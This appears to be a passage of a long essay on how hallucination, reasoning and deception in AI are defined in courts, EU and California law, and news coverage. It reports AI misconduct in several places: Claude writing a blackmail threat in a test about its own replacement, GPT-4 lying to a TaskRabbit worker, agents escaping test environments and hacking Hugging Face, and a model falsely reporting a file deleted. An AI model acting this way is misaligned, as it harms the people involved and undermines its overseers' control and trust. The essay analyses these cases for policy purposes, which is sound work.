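These duties matter even if models make few errors. If a tool got one citation in 100 wrong, and its errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would have a 26% chance of containing at least one mistake. A lawyer who had read about the tool's 1% error rate might still think checking was unnecessary.

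The definition of hallucination could matter more in disputes about advertising. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, describes a California case in which lawyers cited one fabricated decision and misrepresented two others. The lawyers had used Lexis+ AI and pointed out that its maker advertised "hallucination-free legal citations". The court fined them anyway and referred them to the bar. The advertised phrase could mean only that each cited case exists, or also that the tool describes each case correctly. A customer who knows the public sense of "hallucination" would probably expect both.

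Misunderstanding how models work could also affect how judges treat the underlying argument. A Mondaq summary of sanctions imposed by the Sixth Circuit in 2026 suggests that a fake case may show that a claim is meritless, because the software "has no other option but to make up a cite". But the software could report that it found nothing, and it can invent a case even when real ones would have supported the argument. A fake citation is therefore strong evidence that nobody checked it, but much weaker evidence that the client's claim is meritless.

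### What the number of sanctions measures

Elrod wrote that the problem of false citations "is getting worse—not better", and noted that Charlotin had found 239 American cases involving lawyers. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a company's page based on Charlotin's database, gives 14 such decisions in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by October.

These figures support the claim that courts see more false citations, but not that models make more errors. Suppose the share of briefs written with AI rises from 2% to 20%, while the chance that an AI-written brief contains a fake case falls by half. Courts would receive five times as many briefs with fake cases, even though the software had improved. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake cases.

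Like hallucination rates, the counts depend on what they include. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 federal cases in the first three months of 2026. That number is hard to compare with Vaquill's, which includes state courts but leaves out cases in which people represent themselves.

Totals for fines have similar problems. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, puts sanctions in the first quarter of 2026 at at least $145,000, with only $250 in February. But Hersh was fined $2,500 that month, so the tally is incomplete. ComplexDiscovery also lists the Sixth Circuit's penalty as $30,000, while Mondaq calls the sanctions "six figure", apparently because it includes the other side's legal fees.

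### A false murder story as inaccurate data

In Europe, the privacy group noyb has tried to hold the developer responsible for the same kind of error. In a complaint to Norway's data protection authority, noyb (2025) says that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real hometown and the correct number of sons.

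The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase data that isn't. noyb argued that the output was false data about an identifiable person, and that OpenAI hadn't taken every reasonable step to prevent it. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine.

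This argument doesn't depend on an average hallucination rate. One false answer about Holmen could break the law even if ChatGPT were right about everyone else. A model could also get every SimpleQA question about dead politicians wrong without violating this rule, because the GDPR doesn't apply to dead people's data.

The two sides also disagree about what would fix the error. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a reply, apparently from OpenAI, noting that the complaint concerns a version of ChatGPT without web search. noyb acknowledges that search makes a repeat less likely, but notes that the original conversation remains. Web search, which researchers treat as a test condition, is part of the company's defense in this dispute.

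Declining to answer is also contentious. In April 2024, noyb complained about a public figure's incorrect date of birth, the kind of fact Kalai and colleagues use to explain hallucination. According to noyb's press release, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, only block it in response to certain prompts. Kalai and colleagues would count a model that declines to guess a birthday as a success, but noyb argues that a company can't just hide false information that its system still processes. The remedy the law requires may depend on whether a model contains a false date in the way a database does, which is a difficult technical question.

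noyb also stretches OpenAI's words. OpenAI warns users that output "may not always be accurate", which noyb reads as an admission that its model cannot comply with the law. But the law requires reasonable steps against inaccuracy, so admitting that errors occur isn't the same as admitting a violation.

noyb has a stronger argument about the warning itself. It maintains that a disclaimer doesn't remove the duty to be accurate, and a task force of European data protection authorities had taken the same view of ChatGPT in May 2024. An American judge gave a similar warning much more weight. In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings, and partly on the fact that the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. The same disclaimer can therefore help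 a company in a defamation case and do little for it under data protection law.

As the story spread, descriptions of the error made ChatGPT sound more human. In the complaint, noyb explains that a language model calculates which words are likely to appear together. In its press release, noyb described ChatGPT as "telling lies" about Holmen, while Fortune (2025) wrote that it gave a false story "it believed was completely true". These two descriptions contradict each other, and the complaint supports neither. The case doesn't depend on what ChatGPT believed, because the accuracy rule requires neither a lie nor a sincere belief.

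### "Reasoning" in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The word "reasoning" appears in Recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law. According to the recital, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling".

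OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models three months later, so the word can't refer to them. The recital probably uses it in an older technical sense. It mentions "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which programs apply rules to stored facts. AI researchers had called that "reasoning" for decades, without suggesting that the programs thought as people do.

The sense of "reasoning" a court chooses would make little difference to whether the Act covers a system. The recital lists reasoning as one of three options, so a system that only learns from data can still qualify. A company couldn't avoid the Act by citing Apple's puzzle experiments to argue that its chatbot doesn't really reason. Advertising "smart reasoning" alone wouldn't bring a spreadsheet under the Act either, because the software would still have to infer how to produce its outputs.

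The EU AI Act mostly uses the word "accuracy" to address false output. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. News reports about hallucination rates often leave out the metrics. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments that would delay the rules for high-risk systems but leave the definition of an AI system unchanged.

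### A number in place of emergence

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Act's definitions don't use the word "emergent".

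This definition depends on how capable a model is relative to competing models, not on whether its abilities appeared suddenly. A model could therefore meet it even if its developer had predicted every one of its abilities, while a small model with a surprising new skill might not qualify.

Capability is hard to measure, so the EU AI Act uses training computation as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

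A common rule of thumb for pre-training computation is six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 500 billion parameters after about 3.3 trillion. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about 780 billion tokens, used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the threshold. The models in which Wei and colleagues first described emergent abilities would therefore not have met the presumption.

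Computation is still a better stand-in for a model's abilities than the number of parameters, because it also reflects the amount of training, which mattered alongside size in the experiments by Du and colleagues. Regulators can also justify the rule without settling the dispute about metrics. If dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, regulators have a reason to examine large models before those abilities show up in tests, and even if abilities improve smoothly, larger models are likely to have more of them.

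The threshold counts the computation used in training, but not the extra computation a reasoning model can use on each answer to improve its results. OpenAI's o1 scored higher on the AIME by taking the most common of 64 answers, which required no additional training.

The other gap concerns fine-tuning. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with far less computation. A company that caused the same effect by accident would probably not have to assess its modified model as a new one.

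### Hallucination in the Code of Practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply with the rules for general-purpose models. An appendix lists sources of systemic risk, including "propensities", or behavioral tendencies, such as a tendency to "hallucinate". The drafters put that word in quotation marks, as they did with "power-seeking" and "colluding", which suggests they were somewhat uncomfortable comparing models to humans.

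Under the Code, developers should consider hallucination when they identify systemic risks, but it isn't a systemic risk in itself. A chatbot that invents a birthday wouldn't pose such a risk, but an agent that invents a pressure reading while controlling equipment at chemical plants might.

Because the Code gives no definition or metric, developers choose between the technical and public senses themselves. Regulators could compare two companies' reports only if each company explained what it had counted.

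### Deception and control in American law

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI created a category called "dual-use foundation models". These were large, general models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. One example in the order was a model that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

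This definition concerns what a model could do, so the conditions of any particular test matter less. If a model deceived its overseers only in an artificial scenario, officials could still treat the result as evidence of a dangerous ability.

An exact quotation can change a definition if it ends too early. NIST's guidance quotes the order's description of dual-use models but stops before the part about danger. The quoted part describes a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts. By that definition, almost every leading chatbot would be a dual-use model, including one that was no help with weapons or hacking.

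President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September, California passed SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. One type of incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

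The exclusion makes a large difference to some well-known cases, setting aside when they happened and how large the models were:

| Case | Would it count as deception under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 lies to a TaskRabbit worker | No. It deceived the worker, not its developer. |
| Claude blackmails a fictional engineer | Almost certainly not. Anthropic built the scenario to provoke such behavior. |
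| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face | Possibly. The test was for hacking ability, and some agents tried to get past security checks. |

Without the exclusion, a developer would have to report any deception its tests provoked, and could avoid having anything to report by not testing. That would discourage useful research. But the exclusion could also keep a real warning from being reported. If a model deceived its overseers in a realistic test, the developer could argue that the test was "designed to elicit" deception and that it therefore had no incident to report. The result might still appear in the assessments of catastrophic risk that large developers must publish when they release a new model.

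The meaning of "deceptive" in the law is close to the one researchers use. A regulator would look at what the model did to its developer's controls, and wouldn't have to show that the model had beliefs or wanted to survive.

The law uses "loss of control" much more narrowly than the public does. Losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face hack, which a *Time* headline described as a loss of control, wouldn't qualify as a loss-of-control incident under the law unless it had hurt someone.

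SB 53 also compares software with people. One type of catastrophic risk under the law involves a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The "if" is essential because it lets the law cover serious harm without deciding whether software can commit a crime. The website about the Hugging Face hack dropped that "if" from its one-line description.

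### Europe's inquiries and the research exemption

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports", October 2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026). Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

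Some lawyers quoted in the October coverage argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face hack fits this description well.

One possible reply is that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's computers were real. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the simulation, so an escape may not count as such testing.

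The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That wording would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. A defender of the exemption could answer that the duty begins once a company markets a model, and then covers risks from how the company developed it.

Some of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Most headlines left this out, but it may be the most promising reply to a claim that the agents fall under an exemption for work before release. Such an exemption is harder to apply to copies of a released model, even with some of its protections switched off. The phrase "a rogue model" doesn't show whether the model had been released, and an investigation could depend on that.

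Whether the agents intended the attack matters much less under the AI Act. The Act places duties on providers, and none of these arguments requires the Commission to show that a model intended anything. Intent matters more in criminal law. The main EU directive on hacking and its American counterpart both apply to intentional access, and prosecutors would normally have to show that a person or company intended it. Saying that the software acted entirely by itself could therefore help a developer more in a criminal case than in an AI Act investigation.

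### Did news coverage shape the definitions?

Journalists and lawmakers may use the same word because both took it from researchers, so the shared word doesn't show that one group copied the other. The best evidence of influence would be a change between two drafts, with a note, public comment or drafter's statement linking the change to news coverage. A drafter's citation of a news story shows only that the drafter knew about it, because the definition might have been the same without the story.

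By this test, coverage clearly brought some problems to officials' attention, but the evidence that it changed a definition is thin.

| Text | Documented connection | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's guidance, 2024 | Commenters objected to "hallucination" as humanlike. | That news coverage prompted them, or led NIST to choose "confabulation" |
| Chief Justice Roberts's report on 2023 | It notes that AI "made headlines" for hallucination. | That this changed any rule |
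| *Noland*, 2025 | The court mentions reports by "many media sources". | That these reports affected the duty to verify citations |
| *Fletcher*, 2026 | Elrod cites an Associated Press story about *Mata*. | That the court would otherwise have treated Hersh differently |
| AI Act, 2024 | Its definition of AI follows work by international organizations. | That public use of "reasoning" played any part |
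| SB 53, 2025 | It followed a report by experts whom the governor had appointed. | That stories about blackmail led to the rule on deception |

Roberts's report shows how coverage can affect an official account without changing the law. As Nover reports, Roberts wrote that hallucination "caused the lawyers using the application to submit briefs" citing nonexistent cases. In *Mata*, Castel had blamed the lawyers, who ignored repeated warnings. Roberts's sentence shifts some of the responsibility to the software, but the lawyers remained responsible under the rules.

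Elrod wrote in the opinion that the hallucination problem "has no end in sight" because it arises from how developers train and build AI, and cited OpenAI's post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues. In that post, OpenAI does trace hallucinations to training, but it also rejects the claim that they are inevitable. The Decoder had misread OpenAI's work in a similar way, writing that systems like ChatGPT "will always make things up".

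Elrod cited the post, not an article about it, so there is no documented link to the coverage. A judge could easily reach the same conclusion from the post's title and its explanation of pre-training. Elrod may also have meant only that nobody had solved the problem yet, which was true. The difference didn't matter to Hersh, who had to check her brief either way. It could matter in a lawsuit against a developer, where a judge who thinks hallucinations are inevitable might excuse a company that could have trained its model to decline more questions.

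Senator Scott Wiener added the requirements for developers to SB 53 in July 2025, less than two months after headlines about Claude's blackmail test, so the headlines may have influenced the bill. But researchers had been publishing work on deceptive models for years, and Wiener presented the changes as a response to the expert report. The bill's exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception also suggests that the headlines weren't the source, because they left out that the blackmail test was designed to provoke the behavior.

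The best-documented influence was on the decision to regulate large models at all. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In March 2023, the open letter calling for a pause warned of emergent capabilities. The next month, a group of European Parliament members working on the Act responded publicly to the letter and promised rules tailored to foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. But the legislators had other reasons to act, including ChatGPT's rapid spread. The definition they eventually adopted relies on comparison with the most advanced models rather than on the letter's idea of emergence.

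## Proposals for more accurate language and reporting

Legislators can define terms in a law, and California legislators wrote a test condition into SB 53. Most people who describe AI failures follow no such rules, but researchers have suggested that writers avoid humanlike words, report test conditions alongside results, or take more care with the press releases that reporters work from.

### Replacing humanlike words

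In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for naming the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, make the same criticism of "reasoning" and "hallucinating". They argue that such words oversell AI systems and hide the people who build and use them.

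Inie, Zukerman and Bender proposed replacements in the journal *First Monday* in 2026, after studying scientific texts, news articles and company posts. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, lists many of them, including these four:

| Usual wording | Replacement |
|---|---|
| image recognition | image labeling |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| chatbots are good at … | chatbots are good for … |
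| artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |

"Image labeling" is as short as the usual term and describes what the software produces. "The students used ChatGPT" is more accurate than "ChatGPT assisted the students" because "assisted" implies that the students benefited, which a study may not have measured.

The best replacements add a fact. Inie and colleagues wrote product pitches for their experiment on trust, and in one of them drones "watch" a territory. In the plainer version, the drones "record video" of it, which would probably matter to people who live there.

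Replacing "good at" with "good for" is harder to defend. Bender and Inie prefer "good for" because "good at" suggests that a model has skills. Downes (2026) finds the difference small and questions whether humanlike language fools anyone, since people also use it about pets, appliances and the weather. The replacement also works badly for dangerous abilities, because a safety tester who reports that a model is "good for writing scam emails" sounds like they are recommending it.

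Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia article, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term in a funding proposal for a summer project in 1956. According to Bender, it was already a marketing term, because they needed a name to tie together very different research problems and set their work apart from the neighboring field of cybernetics. People now apply the term to chess programs, face-matching software and chatbots, which makes these look like one technology that can do everything.

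The breadth of the term "AI" helps explain why it is so easy to turn a finding about one model into a claim about "AI". But a single chatbot model can now translate, write code and prove theorems, so Bender goes too far in describing the technologies under that label as separate systems, each built for its own purpose. Replacing "AI" with "probabilistic automation" wouldn't solve the problem, because that term is almost as broad and doesn't fit chess programs that follow fixed rules. Reporters can avoid the problem without any new vocabulary by naming the model.

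A replacement term can also introduce a new error. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to call a chain of thought "intermediate computations". "Intermediate text" would be more accurate, because the computations happen inside the network and the text is an incomplete account of them.

Replacing every phrase that describes AI as if it were human would take a great deal of work. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues found such language in 74% of paper abstracts from one year of a leading language-technology conference and in 88% of news articles from the same period.

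A team that included the researcher Mackiewicz searched for verbs like "needs" and "understands" used with "AI" or "ChatGPT" and found that the combinations were uncommon. Mackiewicz told News From The States that a phrase like "AI needs" isn't necessarily humanlike. Bender and Inie disagree, and give "AI systems need more and more power every year" as an example of wording that hides the people responsible. That is a good reason to name the companies that build the systems, but saying that AI needs power doesn't by itself suggest that it has a mind, since people say the same of refrigerators.

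Editors with limited time might start by checking words about competence, such as "knows". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while people who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. The study doesn't show that such words cause misplaced trust, and experiments that changed only the wording have found little immediate effect.

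Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that responsibility also seems less clear when a system is said to have "decided" something. Bender gives an extreme example from September 2025, when Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide on public contracts. "The government will use software to choose contractors" describes the same plan and makes it clear whom to ask about a bad contract.

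Wording is only part of the problem. Bender cites Helen Nissenbaum's four reasons why people lose track of responsibility for software: many people have a hand in it, licenses deny liability, users accept bugs as normal, and everyone tends to blame the computer. Better vocabulary might weaken the habit of blaming the computer, but it wouldn't remove the license terms that deny liability.

### When humanlike words are useful

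The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is often to suppose that it "wants" to protect its queen, even though the program only performs calculations. He called this approach the intentional stance. Someone can adopt it without believing that the program has a mind.

*Trilemma* (2026) studies AI agents that have to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. It defends the word "deceive" on the grounds that researchers who work out an agent's apparent goal from the first half of its run can predict the second half far better than they could otherwise. The paper makes no claim about the agent's mental states, and it acknowledges that the agent's written reasoning fluctuates, so researchers often can't establish what it "believes" at a given moment.

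Some risks are hard to describe without words for mental states. Suppose a model reports that it has deleted a file when it has kept a copy. "The model produced a false sentence" is accurate, but would be just as accurate if the model had got someone's birthday wrong. "The model deceived its overseers" suggests what to expect next, such as more false answers about the file but correct answers about other subjects. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that avoiding talk of mental states makes it difficult to consider strategic deception at all.

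The same paper explains why such descriptions are harder to justify for language models than for people or animals. A different context can easily change what a model appears to believe, and models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

Researchers also disagree about how much evidence "deception" requires. Park and colleagues define it by behavior, as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) calls this definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) also requires the system to privately keep an accurate representation of the facts.

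Facebook's bargaining chatbots, which feigned interest in worthless items, seem to meet the behavioral definition. To show that they also meet the stricter one, researchers would need evidence that the network still represented an item as worthless while the chatbot was asking for it.

Someone who reads "deceived" in a headline can't tell which definition the researchers used. *Trilemma* explains its definition in an appendix, where few reporters are likely to look. A writer could solve this by including the evidence: "The model reported that it had deleted the file, although its own notes recorded that it had kept a copy." Readers can then decide whether to call that a lie.

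*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarizes a middle position from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who suggest treating a chatbot's dialogue as role play. A theatergoer can say that Macbeth murders the king without accusing the actor of anything. Similarly, a reporter could describe Anthropic's blackmail test this way: "Cast as an office assistant facing replacement, Claude wrote a blackmail threat." This wording includes the alarming behavior and part of the test condition without making any claim about what Claude wanted.

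Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah use a similar idea to encourage humanlike descriptions. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), they propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology in human terms. This is compatible with Shanahan's view, since a theatergoer can also use Macbeth's ambition to predict what he will do.

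Describing a model's behavior as role-play can make real harm sound harmless. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real computers, whether or not they were role-playing as hackers.

### Keeping the test conditions with the result

Besides precise wording, Thais expects claims about AI performance to be properly supported and to hold up outside the original experiment. Thais also warns that leaving out uncertainty lets developers gloss over problems with their data. These are good standards for a paper, but a headline writer also needs to know what to keep when space is short.

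Suppose researchers give Model M the tax returns of 200 self-employed people. Without the current tax tables, it calculates the wrong tax for 60 of them. With the tables, it gets only four wrong. Each document about this invented test should keep at least the following:

| | System card | Press release | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Exact version and test date | Name and version | Name |
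| **Task** | How the researchers chose the returns, with examples | 200 returns from self-employed people | Tax returns |
| **Metric** | How large an error counts as wrong | Share of returns with the wrong tax | "Wrong" or "right" |
| **Test condition** | Full prompt, tools and settings | No tax tables, and the result with them | No tax tables |
| **Uncertainty** | Number of runs and margin of error | 30%, with a likely range of 24% to 37% | None |

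The system card has to be the most complete, because the press release and the headline depend on it. The press release needs to include the result with the tax tables so that reporters can tell how much difference the tables made. The headline needs only the most important condition.

| Possible headline | Words | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets taxes wrong 30% of the time | 8 | 35 |
| Model M, without tax tables, got 30% of self-employed returns wrong | 11 | 67 |
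| Model M needs tax tables to get returns right | 9 | 45 |

Including the conditions adds only three words but almost doubles the length, and many editors would cut them. The last headline is much shorter because it leaves out the percentage. It glosses over the four remaining errors, but readers can use the information it gives. When space is tight, it may be better to drop the number than the condition, because "30%" on its own looks precise and can lead readers to the wrong conclusion.

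The same rule should apply to good results. The developer could truthfully advertise that Model M gets 98% of these returns right, but it should add that this requires tax tables, especially if some customers won't have them.

Even a complete description of an experiment can mislead readers about which way its conditions affected the result. Many readers would take "in a fictional scenario" to mean that a model would behave better in real life, but Claude resorted to blackmail more often when it wrote that the situation was real. Besides stating the condition, a report may need a sentence on how it could have affected the result.

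### A randomized trial of press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether more careful press releases lead to more careful news. Nine British press offices sent them drafts of 312 releases about health research. The team randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups and suggested changes:

- In the control group, they suggested an irrelevant change, such as "drink" instead of "beverage".
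- In the second group, they matched the headline and main claim to the evidence. Wine "may increase" cancer risk if the study only observed people, but "increases" it if the study was an experiment.
- In the third, they added a statement about whether the study could establish a cause.
- In the fourth, they made both kinds of change.

The researchers suggested changes only where a press release needed them, and press officers could refuse. For observational studies, the officers accepted 41% of the suggested headline changes, 60% of the changes to main claims and 59% of the caveats. Two researchers then coded each of the 2,257 resulting news stories without knowing which group its press release had been in.

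The table compares the randomly assigned groups, then compares releases by what they actually contained.

| Outcome | Change suggested | Change not suggested | Release was careful | Release was not careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim in the news matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| News story said whether the study could show a cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |
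| Release received coverage (caveat groups) | 53% | 56% | 66% | 52% |

Random assignment gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but the differences between the assigned groups were small, and only the improvement in headlines was statistically significant. That improvement came mainly from releases assigned both changes, where 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% to 52% in the other groups. The trial wasn't designed to test combinations, so this pattern could be due to chance.

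The suggestions could make little difference because many press officers were already being careful. In groups where the team suggested no changes to claims, 82% of the main claims in releases matched the evidence. Press officers may have taken more care because they knew about the trial, or offices that were already improving may have been more likely to join.

Comparing news stories by what their releases actually contained gives much larger differences, but these are only correlations, as in the earlier studies of press releases. Still, the caveats in news stories are hard to explain without the release, because stories almost never included one when the release didn't. Even when the release had a caveat, about four out of five stories left it out.

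The trial found no evidence that caution reduces coverage. Matching claims to the evidence had no detectable effect, and releases that contained caveats received more coverage than the others. In the randomized comparison, coverage was three points lower where the team had suggested caveats, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about six points to a very slight rise, so a small reduction remains possible.

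### Would this work for AI companies?

Adams and colleagues think their findings should apply to other kinds of caveat, because reporters seemed to respond to how confident a claim sounded rather than to the study's design. They say this still needs confirmation.

The press offices in the trial were publicizing peer-reviewed research, whereas an AI company often publishes its own research and the announcement together, without outside review. The trial team could also use a simple rule to decide whether a claim was too strong. There is no simple rule for deciding which test condition matters most, and an AI company would have to make that judgment about its own product.

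The trial measured whether a release led to any news at all. A leading AI company can usually count on that when it launches a model, so the fear of losing coverage may matter less to it. It may worry more about customers and investors, whose reactions the trial didn't measure. But many customers read company posts directly, so they can see a caveat even if every reporter leaves it out.

The greatest risk is selective caution, because a company benefits from stating the conditions behind an embarrassing result and leaving them out for a flattering one. Anthropic stressed that its blackmail scenarios were artificial, while OpenAI didn't mention in its post for customers about o1 that the model's 83% score took 64 attempts per problem. Two different companies made these choices, so the contrast doesn't show that either had a double standard, but each choice suited the company.

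The rule in the health trial was harder to abuse in this way because it called for cautious wording when evidence was weak and direct wording when it was strong. An AI company could adopt a similar rule by reporting the same details for good and bad results. It could also let outside evaluators read the announcement before publication, as the researchers did in the trial, and publish any corrections it refused to make.

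### What each proposal would leave unchanged

No single proposal would prevent all the ways in which claims change as people retell them.

| Change in retelling | Most useful remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A test condition disappears | Keep the most important condition in the headline | Another condition may matter too |
| One model becomes "AI" | Name the model | Readers may generalize anyway |
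| Certainty rises | Match the release to the evidence | The paper itself may be overconfident |
| A correlation becomes a cause | Add an explicit caveat to the release | Most stories may leave it out |
| One metric replaces another | State what the researchers counted | A company can choose the most flattering metric |
| Intention appears | Describe the behavior and the evidence | The plainer version may hide a real risk |
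| A severe finding softens | Report good and bad results in the same way | The company may not publish the finding |

These changes would not prevent every error. Someone had to check the list of training data to correct the *60 Minutes* story about Bengali. A clear announcement also doesn't help if a headline contradicts it, as Computerworld's headline did with OpenAI's post on hallucination.

Careful wording also can't make up for missing information. Reporters who wrote about the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 couldn't describe its full scale until investigators had studied the transcripts and published their findings.
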